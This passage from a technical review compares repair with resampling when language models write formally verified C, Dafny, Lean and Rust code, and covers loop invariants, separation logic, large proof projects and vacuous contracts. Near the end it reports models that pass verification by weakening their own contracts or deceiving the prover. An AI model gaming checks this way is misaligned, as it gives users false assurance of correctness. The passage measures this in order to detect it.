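| Failed proofs and their error messages | 44.5% | 24.5% |

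With only 11 problems, the 18-point gap between full repair and resampling for Qwen could be due to chance, but DeepSeek's 51-point gap is far too large for that. Repair looks worse when tokens are counted, because Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens and its resampling prompt had 115. With 200,000 tokens per run, Qwen's success rate was about 26 points lower with repair than with resampling. When only generated tokens were counted, the two were level at a budget of 20,000.

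VeCoGen's prompts contain only one failed program, so they resemble the single-step test more than these long histories. But in both tests, neither model did detectably better with repair than with resampling.

### Verified code and stronger models

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared repair and resampling on programs with full proofs. Its benchmark contains 77 classical algorithms, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, each with matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The models had to write the code and whatever the verifier needed to prove it correct.

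For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the researchers compared repair with fresh attempts using the same total number of generated programs. For instance, 150 programs could come from 150 fresh attempts or from ten repair chains of 15 rounds each. Repair did not significantly beat fresh attempts in any of the three languages, and the long chains often did worse. Chains made most of their gains within the first three or four rounds.

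Google's Gemini-3 Flash kept improving for much longer, and its success rate in Dafny nearly tripled to 55.8% over the full run of repair rounds. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can use feedback effectively while current open models can't. They may be right, but they did not test Gemini with 15 fresh attempts per task, so some or all of the rise could come from the extra attempts.

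In the same study, independent restarts more than tripled the success rate of Devstral-2, an open-weight model, on the Dafny tasks. It verified 9.1% of them with one chain of repairs and 33.8% with ten separate chains, which took ten times the computation.

The best evidence for feedback comes from a study of Java, a language without built-in proof support. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes FORGE, a system that extracts formal models from Java code and checks them with the verifiers Dafny, Isabelle and FDR4. FORGE turns each failed check into an instruction for changing the Java code. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to write control software for two robots and an underwater vehicle.

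All 15 runs with the loop produced fully verified code within three versions, while none of 30 single attempts did. The runs with the loop had up to three attempts each, so these totals alone don't show that feedback caused the difference. The two groups also seem to have started under different conditions. None of the ten single attempts at the chemical-detecting robot compiled, but in a later experiment four of five first attempts at the same robot passed every check that came before the verifiers.

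The first versions written inside the loops provide a better baseline. The researchers ran ten loops for each program, half with verifier feedback and half without, and every first version failed. If a fresh attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. Even at 26%, at least one of three fresh attempts would succeed about 59% of the time, and the chance of this happening 15 times out of 15 would be about 1 in 2,400. Extra attempts alone are therefore unlikely to explain FORGE's results.

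Wei and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of verifier feedback by hiding the verifiers' results from the model and leaving only compiler errors and similar checks. All 15 of these runs ended with code that failed verification. But each run stopped as soon as the code passed the visible checks, which took one or two versions, so the model had fewer attempts than with verifier feedback and was never told that its code was still wrong. A placebo message reading "verification failed" would have kept the runs going and shown whether the details of the feedback mattered.

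The details probably did matter for the clash with the reserved word `clock`, which appeared in all ten single attempts at the ground-robot program. New attempts would probably have repeated the mistake, but one message identifying the word is enough to fix it.

### When a message helps

A model keeps making mistakes like the `clock` error and the obsolete Lean syntax because it lacks a piece of information. Resampling does little for these, since each new attempt starts from the same prompt without that information. Other mistakes, such as a reversed comparison or a forgotten case, vary from one attempt to the next. A fresh program may well avoid them, while a model given a repair prompt may copy the rest of a bad solution.

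Feedback is therefore most useful when it supplies a fact that the model would otherwise lack. Compiler errors often do this, as they can identify an undeclared variable and the line where it appears. However, VeCoGen rarely passes compiler errors to the model, because it favours programs that compile when choosing a parent. The model usually receives messages about unproved goals, which are vaguer.

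In the Exams problem, for example, fresh samples were likely to contain loops again, and the report of an unproved postcondition didn't identify the loop as the obstacle. A simple check for the words `for` and `while` could have triggered a much more useful instruction to do the same calculation without a loop.

The quality of the first attempt matters too. Across six configurations of small code models, Verma found that showing a failed program did less harm when the model solved more tasks at the first attempt, with a correlation of 0.96. A straight line through those six points gives a rough estimate that the harm would reach zero at a first-attempt success rate of about 85%. The trend makes sense, because a mostly correct program is a better starting point than one built on the wrong idea.

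Model size alone does not determine whether feedback helps. Li and Li's Qwen model was almost four times as large as the largest model Verma tested, yet it did badly when shown its own failed proofs. This may be because Li and Li chose problems that Qwen rarely solved, so most of its failed proofs were probably far from correct.

In İşcan's main experiment on 290 cases, full repair solved eight fewer cases than resampling when the failed program had passed none of the visible tests, and ten more when it had passed at least a third of them. This suggests repairing near misses and resampling when the program passes no visible tests. But İşcan found this pattern only by dividing the data after the experiment, and in a follow-up on near misses, repair did no better than a placebo.

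For VeCoGen, this would support choosing a parent by its test results if the tests measure closeness well, but the Exams example showed that they may not.

None of these equal-budget tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models write better first attempts and may be better at rejecting a bad approach, which would make repair less harmful. But they also solve more problems with fresh attempts, which leaves fewer for repair to solve.

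### Mixing fresh programs and repairs

A tool can use more than one method in a run. In *Code Repair with LLMs Gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used Thompson sampling to divide repair attempts between the most promising program and others that had received few attempts. They found that this solved more problems with fewer model calls.

Their method represents the estimated chance of repairing a program by a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its average is a / (a + b), where each success adds to a and each failure adds to b. Suppose one program starts with a = 8 and b = 4, so its estimated chance is 67%, and another starts at 50%. After eight failed repairs of the first, b is 12 and its estimate has dropped to 40%, so the software will now usually pick the second. VeCoGen doesn't track past failures this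 way, so it can choose another close copy of the same failed program in every round.

Later systems extend this idea. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) cites one that decides whether to generate more alternatives or make more repairs, and another that takes the remaining budget into account. The paper also presents CodeTriage, which learns to judge from the failed program and a proposed edit whether the edit is worth pursuing. Unit test scores can't show this before the edited program has run.

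Even a fixed mixture offers some protection when nobody knows which method suits a problem. Take two made-up problems. On one, each fresh program has a 10% chance of success and each repair has 2%. On the other, the chances are reversed. With ten independent programs, the results are:

| Ten programs | Fresh programs work better | Repairs work better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh | 65% | 18% | 42% |
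| All repairs | 18% | 65% | 42% |
| Five of each | 47% | 47% | 47% |

The mixture isn't the best on either problem, but it has the highest average. The real evidence suggests favoring fresh programs. In the Lean experiment by Deng and colleagues, generating five fresh candidates per proof step solved more theorems than generating three and allowing up to one repair each, even though the repair approach could use up to six model calls per step.

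VeCoGen could reasonably replace its ten repairs of one parent with six or seven fresh programs and one repair for each of three or four different failed programs. No experiment has tested this exact split on C code. It follows Olausson and colleagues in favouring many starting points over many repairs of the same program, and it keeps some repairs for mistakes that resampling can't fix. The software can also compare the text of each repair with its parent and, if they are almost identical, skip the verifier and use the next call to generate a fresh program.

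## Can the method handle loops, pointers and larger programs?

VeCoGen's results all come from short functions without loops, because someone would have to write an invariant for each loop. Some useful code has no loops, such as Scania's truck modules, but most C programs step through arrays, lists or buffers. To verify those programs, a tool has to find invariants and track which pointers refer to the same memory.

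### A loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n

This function has a contract above it and four more clauses above its loop:

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= n <= 65535;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures 2 * \result == n * (n + 1);
*/
int sum_to(int n)
{
    int i = 0;
    int s = 0;
    /*@ loop invariant range: 0 <= i <= n;
        loop invariant total: 2 * s == i * (i + 1);
        loop assigns i, s;
        loop variant n - i;
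    */
    while (i < n) {
        i = i + 1;
        s = s + i;
    }
    return s;
}
```

The sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2, and the contract doubles both sides to avoid the division. The limit of 65,535 is the largest n whose sum fits in a 32-bit `int`.

WP can't work backward through a loop as it does through an assignment, because the number of passes isn't known in advance, so it uses the invariant instead. At the loop, WP discards all facts about the variables in the `loop assigns` clause, here i and s, except those in the invariant. Because n isn't listed in the clause, WP treats it as unchanged. Without the clause, WP would have to allow for the loop changing anything.

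The invariant leads to three groups of goals:

- **Entry.** Before the loop, i and s are both 0. WP needs 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, which follows from the contract, and 2 × 0 = 0 × 1.
- **Preservation.** Suppose that the invariant holds and i < n, so the body runs. It changes i to i + 1 and s to s + i + 1. The new i is still at most n, because i was a whole number below n. Doubling the new total gives 2s + 2(i + 1) = i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2), which is the invariant with i + 1 in place of i.
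- **Exit.** The loop stops when i < n is false. Since the invariant gives i ≤ n, i must equal n, and therefore 2s = n(n + 1), as the contract requires.

This is a proof by induction, so it holds whether the loop makes three passes or 65,535. The `loop variant`, n − i, shows that the loop stops, because it is at least 1 whenever the body runs and falls by 1 on each pass.

The overflow checks also need the invariant. The new total is at most 65,535 × 65,536 / 2 = 2,147,450,880, just below the largest `int`, but WP can prove this only if the invariant relates s to i. The proof involves multiplying variables, so a solver may take longer on it than on the other goals.

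### Invariants that don't work

With the C code unchanged, small changes to the invariant have very different effects:

| Invariant | True before and after every pass? | What WP can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ i ≤ n and 2s = i(i + 1) | Yes | Nothing |
| 0 ≤ i ≤ n | Yes | The postcondition, and that `s + i` doesn't overflow |
| 0 ≤ i and 2s = i(i + 1) | Yes | The postcondition |
| s ≥ 0 | Yes | Preservation, the postcondition, and that `s + i` doesn't overflow |
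| 0 ≤ i < n and 2s = i(i + 1) | No | Entry and preservation |

The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n is true but too weak on its own. After the loop, WP can derive that i equals n but nothing about s, so it cannot prove the postcondition even though the code is correct. The same happened with the `while` loop for the Exams problem.

Leaving out the upper limit on i causes a similar failure. WP can then prove only that i is at least n when the loop stops. For n = 3, it cannot rule out i = 5 and s = 15, which satisfy 2s = i(i + 1) but not the contract.

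The invariant s ≥ 0 is also true, but WP can't prove that each loop iteration preserves it. s stays non-negative only because i does, and the invariant doesn't constrain i. Adding 0 ≤ i lets WP prove preservation, but proving the postcondition still requires the exact formula.

The last invariant is false, since i equals n after the final pass. WP would still prove the postcondition, because it assumes the invariant holds when the loop ends. At that point i < n contradicts the loop's exit condition, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. A proof of the postcondition therefore counts only if WP also proves the invariant it relies on. This is another reason to be careful about ranking candidates by the number of proved goals.

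Because WP proves the invariant as well as using it, nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. A bad invariant can't make a wrong program pass, though it can make a correct one fail. VeCoGen could therefore drop its ban on loops and ask the model for invariants, as long as it prevented the model from changing the contract. The feedback could also be more specific than it is for loop-free code. If preservation fails, the invariant is either false or needs another fact to support it. If only the postcondition fails and the code is correct, the invariant probably needs to be stronger.

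### Letting the model write everything

Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoICE*, went further. Their system starts from an English requirement, and the model writes the C code, the contract and the invariants, which also lets it choose a contract that is easy to satisfy. Instead of repairing one program, AutoICE keeps a small population of them and improves it in the manner of biological evolution:

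1. The model writes five programs. Each takes two calls, one for the C code and one for the ACSL. Some prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, and others use step-back prompting, in which the model considers the general principle behind a problem before solving it.
2. Frama-C scores each program. A program gets one point if Frama-C accepts its syntax and another if WP proves all its goals.
3. Two of the best programs survive unchanged into the next generation.
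4. In crossover, the software picks two parents at random from those with the highest score. The model sees both programs and their verification reports, and rewrites one parent using whatever the other does better. It then does the same with the roles reversed.
5. In mutation, which happens to each new program with a probability of one half, the model sees that program alone with its report and tries to fix it.
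6. Crossover and mutation continue until there are four new programs. After five generations, or as soon as a program verifies, the search stops.

The score is much coarser than VeCoGen's unit tests. A program with one unproved goal gets the same single point as one with ten, so selection mostly removes programs with syntax errors.

In one example, crossover repaired two faulty versions of a function that finds the largest number in an array. One parent had valid syntax, but its invariant required i < n, the same mistake as in the last row of the table above. It also lacked a loop variant and the condition n > 0, which the function needs because it starts by reading the first element. The other parent had the variant and the condition, but it used `-->` where ACSL requires `==>` and called a predicate that doesn't exist. Each parent had what the other lacked, and both rewritten programs verified.

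In the mutation example, the function was the same but its invariant was too weak. The report named the postcondition as the goal that had failed. The model worked out that the invariant said nothing about `max`, the variable that holds the largest number so far, and added two facts:

- Every element already checked is at most `max`.
- Some element already checked equals `max`.

When the loop ends, the whole array has been checked, so these facts imply the postcondition. A vague message was enough here because the model could infer what the proof was missing. But Luo and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such repairs succeed.

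### Evolution against plain repair

For comparison, Luo and colleagues built a plain repair loop that writes one program with the same two-step prompts and then repairs it up to 38 times, fixing the syntax errors Frama-C reports before any unproved goals. The loop makes at most 40 calls. When AutoICE finds no verified program, it makes 40 calls on average: 10 for the initial population, 20 for crossover and an average of 10 for mutation. Such a run can use 30 to 50 calls.

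All models ran at temperature 1. The main test was FM-ALPACA, a set of 56 tasks that other researchers had generated with GPT-4o. These are the numbers of programs that WP proved in a single run of each method:

| Model | Single attempt | Plain repair | AutoICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 of 56 (41%) | 46 of 56 (82%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 56 (18%) | 38 of 56 (68%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
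| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 56 (4%) | 23 of 56 (41%) | 25 of 56 (45%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 of 56 (7%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice between repair and evolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro verified more programs in one attempt than Qwen2.5-72B did with either loop. Repair added 23 tasks for Gemini and 28 for DeepSeek-R1 but only two for Qwen2.5-72B, so a model may have to be strong before it can use the verifier's feedback.

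The smaller Qwen model doesn't fit this explanation. It has about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B, yet repair helped it solve 21 more tasks. Over five runs, the small model averaged 36% with plain repair and the large one 9%, so the result wasn't due to one lucky run. Syntax wasn't the main obstacle for the large model either. After repair, Frama-C accepted the syntax of 71% of its programs, but WP proved only 11%. The large model may have written more demanding contracts that were harder to prove. The table supports using a strong reasoning model, but not judging a model's strength by its size.

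Evolution's advantage over plain repair was also smaller across repeated runs. Over five runs with Gemini, AutoICE averaged 90.4% and plain repair 85.4%, a gap of 5 percentage points instead of the 14 in the single run. Each method solved 55 of the 56 tasks in at least one of the five runs.

That pattern suggests plain repair often failed because its first program was bad. Plain repair spends all its calls on descendants of one program, while AutoICE starts with five. Olausson and colleagues had already found that more starting points help repair, and Zhao and colleagues had found that long repair chains often do worse than fresh attempts. The experiment didn't test five separate repair chains of eight calls each, which would have used the same budget and shown whether crossover and mutation add anything beyond the extra starting programs. It also didn't test 40 fresh attempts. Five single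 attempts with Gemini solved 39 tasks at least once, so fresh attempts alone would probably have closed some of the gap.

Luo and colleagues did test AutoICE with parts removed, using another model, Qwen3-32B, on 12 tasks with five runs each:

| Version | Average solve rate |
|---|---|
| Complete AutoICE | 75% |
| Without mutation | 62% |
| Without crossover | 52% |
| Initial population only | 25% |
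| Initial population only, with code and ACSL written in one call | 10% |

The version with only the initial population makes 10 calls instead of 40, so its low rate partly reflects the smaller budget. Removing crossover or mutation may also have reduced the number of calls. Still, the crossover result suggests that two failed programs in a prompt don't always confuse a model, at least when the prompt includes instructions for combining them. This is relevant to VeCoGen, which shows the model only one failed program at a time.

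The original FM-ALPACA requirements describe the preconditions, postconditions and loop annotations in English, which would be hard for a programmer who doesn't know ACSL to write. Luo and colleagues therefore made a second version that describes only what the function does. With this version, the number of verified programs Gemini produced in single attempts fell from 23 to 15, but with AutoICE it still produced 50. DeepSeek-R1 with AutoICE produced 44, one more than with the original requirements. With feedback and enough attempts, these two models could write suitable annotations without an English description of them.

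Luo and colleagues count a program as verified once it passes WP and don't mention the RTE checks. Without those checks, WP would accept `sum_to` even if its contract had no upper limit on n.

### Recursion instead of loops

SynVer, the system by Mukherjee and colleagues that restricts the form of its programs, avoids invariants by replacing loops with recursion, in which a function calls itself. The sum then becomes:

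```c
int sum_to(int n)
{
    if (n == 0) return 0;
    return n + sum_to(n - 1);
}
```

A verifier handles a function call by relying on the called function's contract. Here the function calls itself, so the verifier relies on the same contract it is trying to prove. For a positive n, the call with n − 1 returns some r for which 2r = (n − 1)n. The function returns n + r, and 2(n + r) = 2n + (n − 1)n = n(n + 1). The contract takes the place of the loop invariant, so nobody has to write anything extra.

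This argument assumes that the recursion ends. If the body of `sum_to` were only `return sum_to(n);`, the function would never return, but it would still pass the check, because the check assumes about the inner call exactly what it has to prove about the outer one. SynVer's proofs establish only that a function either runs forever or ends in a state that meets its specification. In Frama-C, a contract can rule out endless recursion with a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that must shrink with every recursive call.

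Recursion also uses memory for each unfinished call, and `sum_to(65535)` has 65,536 unfinished calls at once. Patil and colleagues told the model to avoid recursion for this kind of reason, in the safety rules of their prompt for Scania's code. SynVer's use of recursion to avoid invariants therefore won't work for much of the code that most needs verification.

GPT-5 mini, which writes SynVer's programs, followed the restrictions at the first attempt on all 48 test problems, much more reliably than GPT-3.5-turbo followed VeCoGen's ban on loops. The instruction matters, since only 18 programs had the right form in a separate test on 43 of the problems where the prompt didn't mention the restrictions. SynVer also checks the form of each program and tells the model which rule it broke, although GPT-5 mini never needed this feedback.

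### Pointers and separate memory

Two pointers can hold the same address, and a proof has to account for this. Suppose a function stores the smaller of two numbers at the address `lo` and then the larger at `hi`. If a caller passes the same address for both, the second write overwrites the first result. An ACSL contract can rule this out with `requires \separated(lo, hi)`.

That works well for two pointers, but a linked list has one for every element. Each node holds a value and the address of the next node, and the contract has to describe a chain of unknown length. SynVer's specifications use separation logic, which was designed for this. Its main symbol, written `*`, means that two descriptions hold for parts of memory that don't overlap. For a function that joins two lists, Mukherjee and colleagues write the conditions roughly as follows, where `++` joins two sequences of values:

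- Before: (h1 points to the list l₁) `*` (h2 points to the list l₂)
- After: the result points to the list l₁ `++` l₂

The `*` matters because a call to `append(h, h)` on a non-empty list would connect its last node back to its first, producing a list with no end. In the form that SynVer asks for, the function looks like this:

```c
struct sll *append(struct sll *h1, struct sll *h2)
{
    if (h1 == NULL) return h2;
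    h1->next = append(h1->next, h2);
    return h1;
}
```

If the first list, l₁, is empty, the function returns the second list, l₂. Otherwise l₁ is a node with value x followed by the rest of the list. By the function's own specification, the recursive call joins the rest to l₂. It can't change the node with x, because that node lies outside the memory described in the call's precondition. Linking this node to the joined list gives x, then the rest, then l₂, which is l₁ `++` l₂. Without the guarantee of separate memory, the proof would have to consider whether each write had altered any other node.

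Automatic solvers can't complete most of these proofs, so SynVer builds them in the Rocq proof checker. A fixed procedure handles the routine steps. When it gets stuck, GPT-5 mini suggests up to five possible next steps, and Rocq tries them in order. The software rejects a step that causes an error, changes nothing, leads back to a goal that is already open, or more than doubles the length of the statement to prove. If the model labels a goal unsolvable, the software goes back one level and tries something else. It stops after 50 calls to the model.

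The system fully proved 34 of the 48 programs:

| Type of program | Fully proved |
|---|---|
| Numbers and arrays | 11 of 19 |
| Pointers, linked lists and trees | 21 of 24 |
| Programs that call other specified functions | 2 of 5 |

Pointers were not the main difficulty, although five of the 21 successes in that group are tiny functions that swap or assign values. Many of the failures in the first group are functions that search arrays, for example to find the first odd number or the last position of a value. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the hardest specifications combine statements about all elements with statements about at least one element. They attribute three of the 14 incomplete proofs to the model choosing a wrong value where a proof step required a specific one. In the others, the model mostly suggested steps that Rocq rejected, that led back to an earlier goal or that the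 proof didn't need.

The researchers also inspected the 14 programs and judged them all correct. Writing the code is no longer the bottleneck for problems of this size, since GPT-5 mini took about 11 seconds on average to write a program, while the failed proof attempts averaged nearly two hours.

An expert can still complete more proofs than the model. On 42 of the programs, SynVer completed 30 proofs. A verification expert completed 36 without a language model, after spending about 100 hours writing a better automatic procedure.

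SynVer also compares English descriptions with formal specifications. When the prompt had an English description and a meaningless function name, GPT-5 mini wrote 43 correct programs out of 43. With only the formal specification and a meaningless name, it wrote 39. All four errors involved memory. Three programs copied a list instead of changing it in place, and one returned a null pointer instead of freeing a tree. The model could apparently work out from the formal specification what the values should be more easily than what should happen to the memory that held them.

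### From one function to a whole program

Contracts let a verifier check a large program one function at a time. This function adds the numbers from k + 1 to m by calling `sum_to` twice:

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= k <= m <= 65535;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures 2 * \result == m * (m + 1) - k * (k + 1);
*/
int sum_between(int k, int m)
{
    return sum_to(m) - sum_to(k);
}
```

At each call to `sum_to`, WP checks that the argument meets the function's `requires` clause and then assumes its `ensures` clause. This gives one equation for m and one for k, and subtracting them gives the result. WP doesn't analyze the loop inside `sum_to` for this proof. A program with a hundred such functions needs a hundred separate proofs, but the number of functions doesn't make any one proof harder.

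The drawback is that every function needs a contract strong enough for all its callers. If the contract for `sum_to` guaranteed only a non-negative result, WP could not prove `sum_between`, even though both functions would be correct. SynVer does not let the model add helper functions because they would have no specification. With VeCoGen, a person would have to decide how to divide the program and write a contract for each part before the model could start.

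Very little existing C code comes with such contracts. Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *CASP*, searched two large public collections of source code for C functions that Frama-C could verify:

| Stage | C files left |
|---|---|
| Files in the two collections | 25.7 million |
| Contain ACSL | 2,958 |
| Need nothing beyond the standard C libraries | 1,180 |
| Verify without changes | 292 |
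| Verify after repair by a language model | 177 more |

Only about one file in 8,700 contained any ACSL. Language models have therefore been trained on far more C than ACSL, which may help explain why they make up symbols such as `-->`.

The repairs also tested verifier feedback. Gemini 2.0 Flash received each failing file with a list of its unproved goals and had up to seven rounds to fix it. It fixed 177 of 888 files (20%). Some of the rest may have been impossible to fix with small changes, since their authors had never got them to verify either. The model could edit the specifications as well as the code, so Hertzberg and colleagues told it to change as little as possible and to state what it thought the author had intended. They also inspected every function in the final dataset by hand.

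The result is CASP, a set of 506 C functions, each with a contract that it provably meets. CASP has more than 30 times as many problems as VeCoSet, so testing models on it could settle many of the comparisons that VeCoSet's 15 problems left open. But it can't be used to measure how well a model handles larger programs, because Hertzberg and colleagues kept only functions that don't depend on other functions in the same file.

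### Proofs about existing software

The largest recent projects start from finished programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a partner called Theorem. Claude patched bugs it found on the way, but it did not write the libraries from contracts, so the project is better evidence of whether models can do large proofs than of whether VeCoGen's method scales.

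The properties came from fuzz tests, which run part of a library on huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Each test already contains the code that passes an input to the library, so the researchers could go from checking that random inputs cause no crash to proving that no input does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 tests, each showing that the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input below 64 MB. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq checked the proofs.

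OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much for anyone to read, but this isn't necessary because Rocq checks every step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

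These proofs succeeded on code with loops and pointers. A program that reads 64 MB of input may go through a loop millions of times, so a proof has to use invariants or some equivalent form of induction. But the property proved is much weaker than a typical contract. An XML library that ignored its input and exited at once would never crash, so it would satisfy the theorem. The project could cover so many libraries partly because no one had to write down what each of them should compute.

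The guarantee also covers only the parts of a library that the tests reach, in a version compiled for RISC-V processors that runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Compiling the same source code for an Intel or Arm processor produces different instructions, which these proofs don't cover. OpenNET lists threads, libraries loaded while a program runs, and abnormal hardware behaviour among the remaining risks. EconoTimes reports that the published material includes specifications for tests that Claude could not prove.

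One smaller part of the project is close to VeCoGen's task. Claude generated a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard Python interpreter, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The generated interpreter is far larger than anything in VeCoSet, so a current model can produce a substantial new program together with its proof, but this is a single example and gives no solve rate.

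AI agents can also prove more about existing code than that it doesn't crash. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified machine code and total about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

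The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define security, and Lean can't check that those lines are right. A person guided the agent that wrote the specification. The agents that searched for proofs worked on their own, and the software accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

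## What does an accepted program guarantee?

If WP and RTE prove every goal for a function, including termination, then every call that satisfies the `requires` clauses returns without any of the runtime errors that RTE checks for, changes only the memory listed in `assigns`, and leaves every `ensures` clause true. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues write that a program verified against their example contract is "guaranteed to implement the intended behavior correctly". That claim is broader than the proof supports, because WP checks the program only against the contract, not against the author's intention.

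Even this claim depends on several assumptions. The callers must satisfy the `requires` clauses, which is checked only if the callers are verified too. The verifier's model of C must also match the machine. The proof of `sum_to` relies on a 32-bit `int`. On a processor with a 16-bit `int`, the same code would overflow from n = 256.

Models of C differ from the language standard in subtler ways too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, verified existing C libraries in Rocq using a formal model of C called Clight, and they list four differences. One concerns this code:

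```c
int *p;
{ int x = 7; p = &x; }
return *p;
```

Under the C standard, a variable declared inside a block no longer exists after the block ends, so reading it through a leftover pointer is undefined behaviour. Clight keeps the variable until the function returns, so code that does this could still be proved correct. Clight also omits C's restrictions on reading memory through a pointer of the wrong type, so the proofs hold for the compiled program only if the compiler doesn't rely on those restrictions when optimising. Frama-C has its own model of C, with different simplifications.

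The remaining assumptions are that the verification tools and the compiler work correctly. A bug in WP, Why3 or a solver could cause a false goal to be reported as valid, and a compiler bug could produce machine code that doesn't match the verified source. Rocq reduces the first risk by checking every proof step with a small core program, whereas WP normally accepts a solver's result without checking it.

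### What termination adds

Many proofs, including SynVer's, establish only partial correctness, so they also accept a function that runs forever. Take this as the whole body of the Exams function:

```c
/*@ loop assigns \nothing; */
while (1) ;
```

The loop could end only if 1 were false, and from this contradiction WP can prove any postcondition. Only the termination goal fails.

VeCoGen's functions have no loops, so termination is rarely in doubt. Proving termination matters more when a model may write loops or recursion. But a termination proof sets no time limit. Scania's scheduler calls each module every 10 milliseconds, and a module could run longer than that and still meet its contract.

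### Three contracts that accept useless programs

A good contract for Exams requires 2n ≤ k ≤ 5n and an output of max(0, 3n − k). In the following version, someone has swapped the two bounds on k:

```c
/*@ requires 1 <= n <= 50 && 5*n <= k <= 2*n;
    requires \valid(out);
    assigns *out;
    ensures *out == \max(0, 3*n - k);
*/
void exams(int n, int k, int *out) { *out = 7; }
```

No k is both at least 5n and at most 2n when n is positive. WP has to prove P ⟹ W, and since P is always false, the implication is true for any W. The program verifies, but the guarantee covers no calls. Verifying a caller would expose the mistake, because no caller could satisfy the `requires` clause, but a tool that verifies one function at a time never makes this check. WP's smoke tests option tries to prove "false" from the preconditions, and a successful proof reveals the contradiction.

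In the next contract, the author wanted the answer to lie between 0 and n but typed `||` (or) instead of `&&` (and):

```c
/*@ requires 1 <= n <= 50 && 2*n <= k <= 5*n;
    requires \valid(out);
    assigns *out;
    ensures 0 <= *out || *out <= n;
*/
void exams(int n, int k, int *out) { }
```

Every integer is either at least 0 or below a positive n, so the postcondition is always true. Even an empty function body passes verification, because `assigns` permits a write without requiring one.

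The last contract omits a case:

```c
/*@ requires 1 <= n <= 50 && 2*n <= k <= 5*n;
    requires \valid(out);
    assigns *out;
    ensures k >= 3*n ==> *out == 0;
*/
void exams(int n, int k, int *out) { *out = 0; }
```

The specification places no condition on the output when k is below 3n, the only case that needs any arithmetic. This omission is easy to overlook because everything the specification does state is true. For n = 4 and k = 10, the verified program gives 0 instead of 2.

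### When the model writes the contract

In VeCoGen, a person writes the contract before the model starts, so a repair can change only the code. Systems such as AutoICE let the model write both the contract and the code. A repair can then improve the code or weaken the contract, and the verifier can accept the result in either case.

Most accepted programs can have weak contracts even if the model writes weak contracts no more often than complete ones. Suppose it writes each kind half the time, and that programs verify 10% of the time under the complete contract and 80% under the weak one. If the software stops at the first accepted program, that program will have the weak contract in 89% of runs.

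In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust tasks, then evaluated the contracts in 7,081 programs that Verus accepted. They looked for contradictory preconditions and always-true postconditions, tested each contract on examples, and compared it with a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three checks.

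Only 104 programs (1.5%) had a contract with no content, meaning a precondition that was always false or a postcondition that was always true. The check for such contracts would miss the `||` mistake above because it examines the postcondition without assuming that n is positive. Incomplete contracts were a bigger problem. One function had to return the shortest list in a collection, but its contract required only the right length, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

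The 42.3% figure may be too low. More than half of the flagged programs were flagged only because Verus failed to prove that two contracts matched, which doesn't show that the contracts differ. About 24% of the accepted programs had firmer evidence against them, such as a counterexample.

Acceptance was still a good sign on average. Verus proved that 46.8% of the accepted programs' contracts were equivalent to the reference, compared with 14.5% for programs that failed at the proof stage. Weak contracts therefore didn't dominate as they do in the made-up example. But acceptance was unreliable for comparing systems. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus got more programs accepted than StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%), but 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions were always true, against 0.4% of StarVerus's.

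*LiveFMBench* (Lin, Tian and Lu, 2026) tested how well models write ACSL specifications for existing C programs. Some accepted answers deceived the prover or ignored the surrounding code, and excluding them lowered measured accuracy by about 20%. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found the opposite problem with another C verifier: 92% of the preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the programs verified.

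### "Verified" programs with nothing to prove

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single verification rate hides three ways to fail: the verifier may reject the program, it may accept a program whose proof has no link to a specification, or it may accept one whose proof is linked to a specification that doesn't capture what the user asked for.

To look for missing links, they reproduced a 2025 method by Yue Li and others that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs:

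| Problem set | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Postcondition linked to a specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
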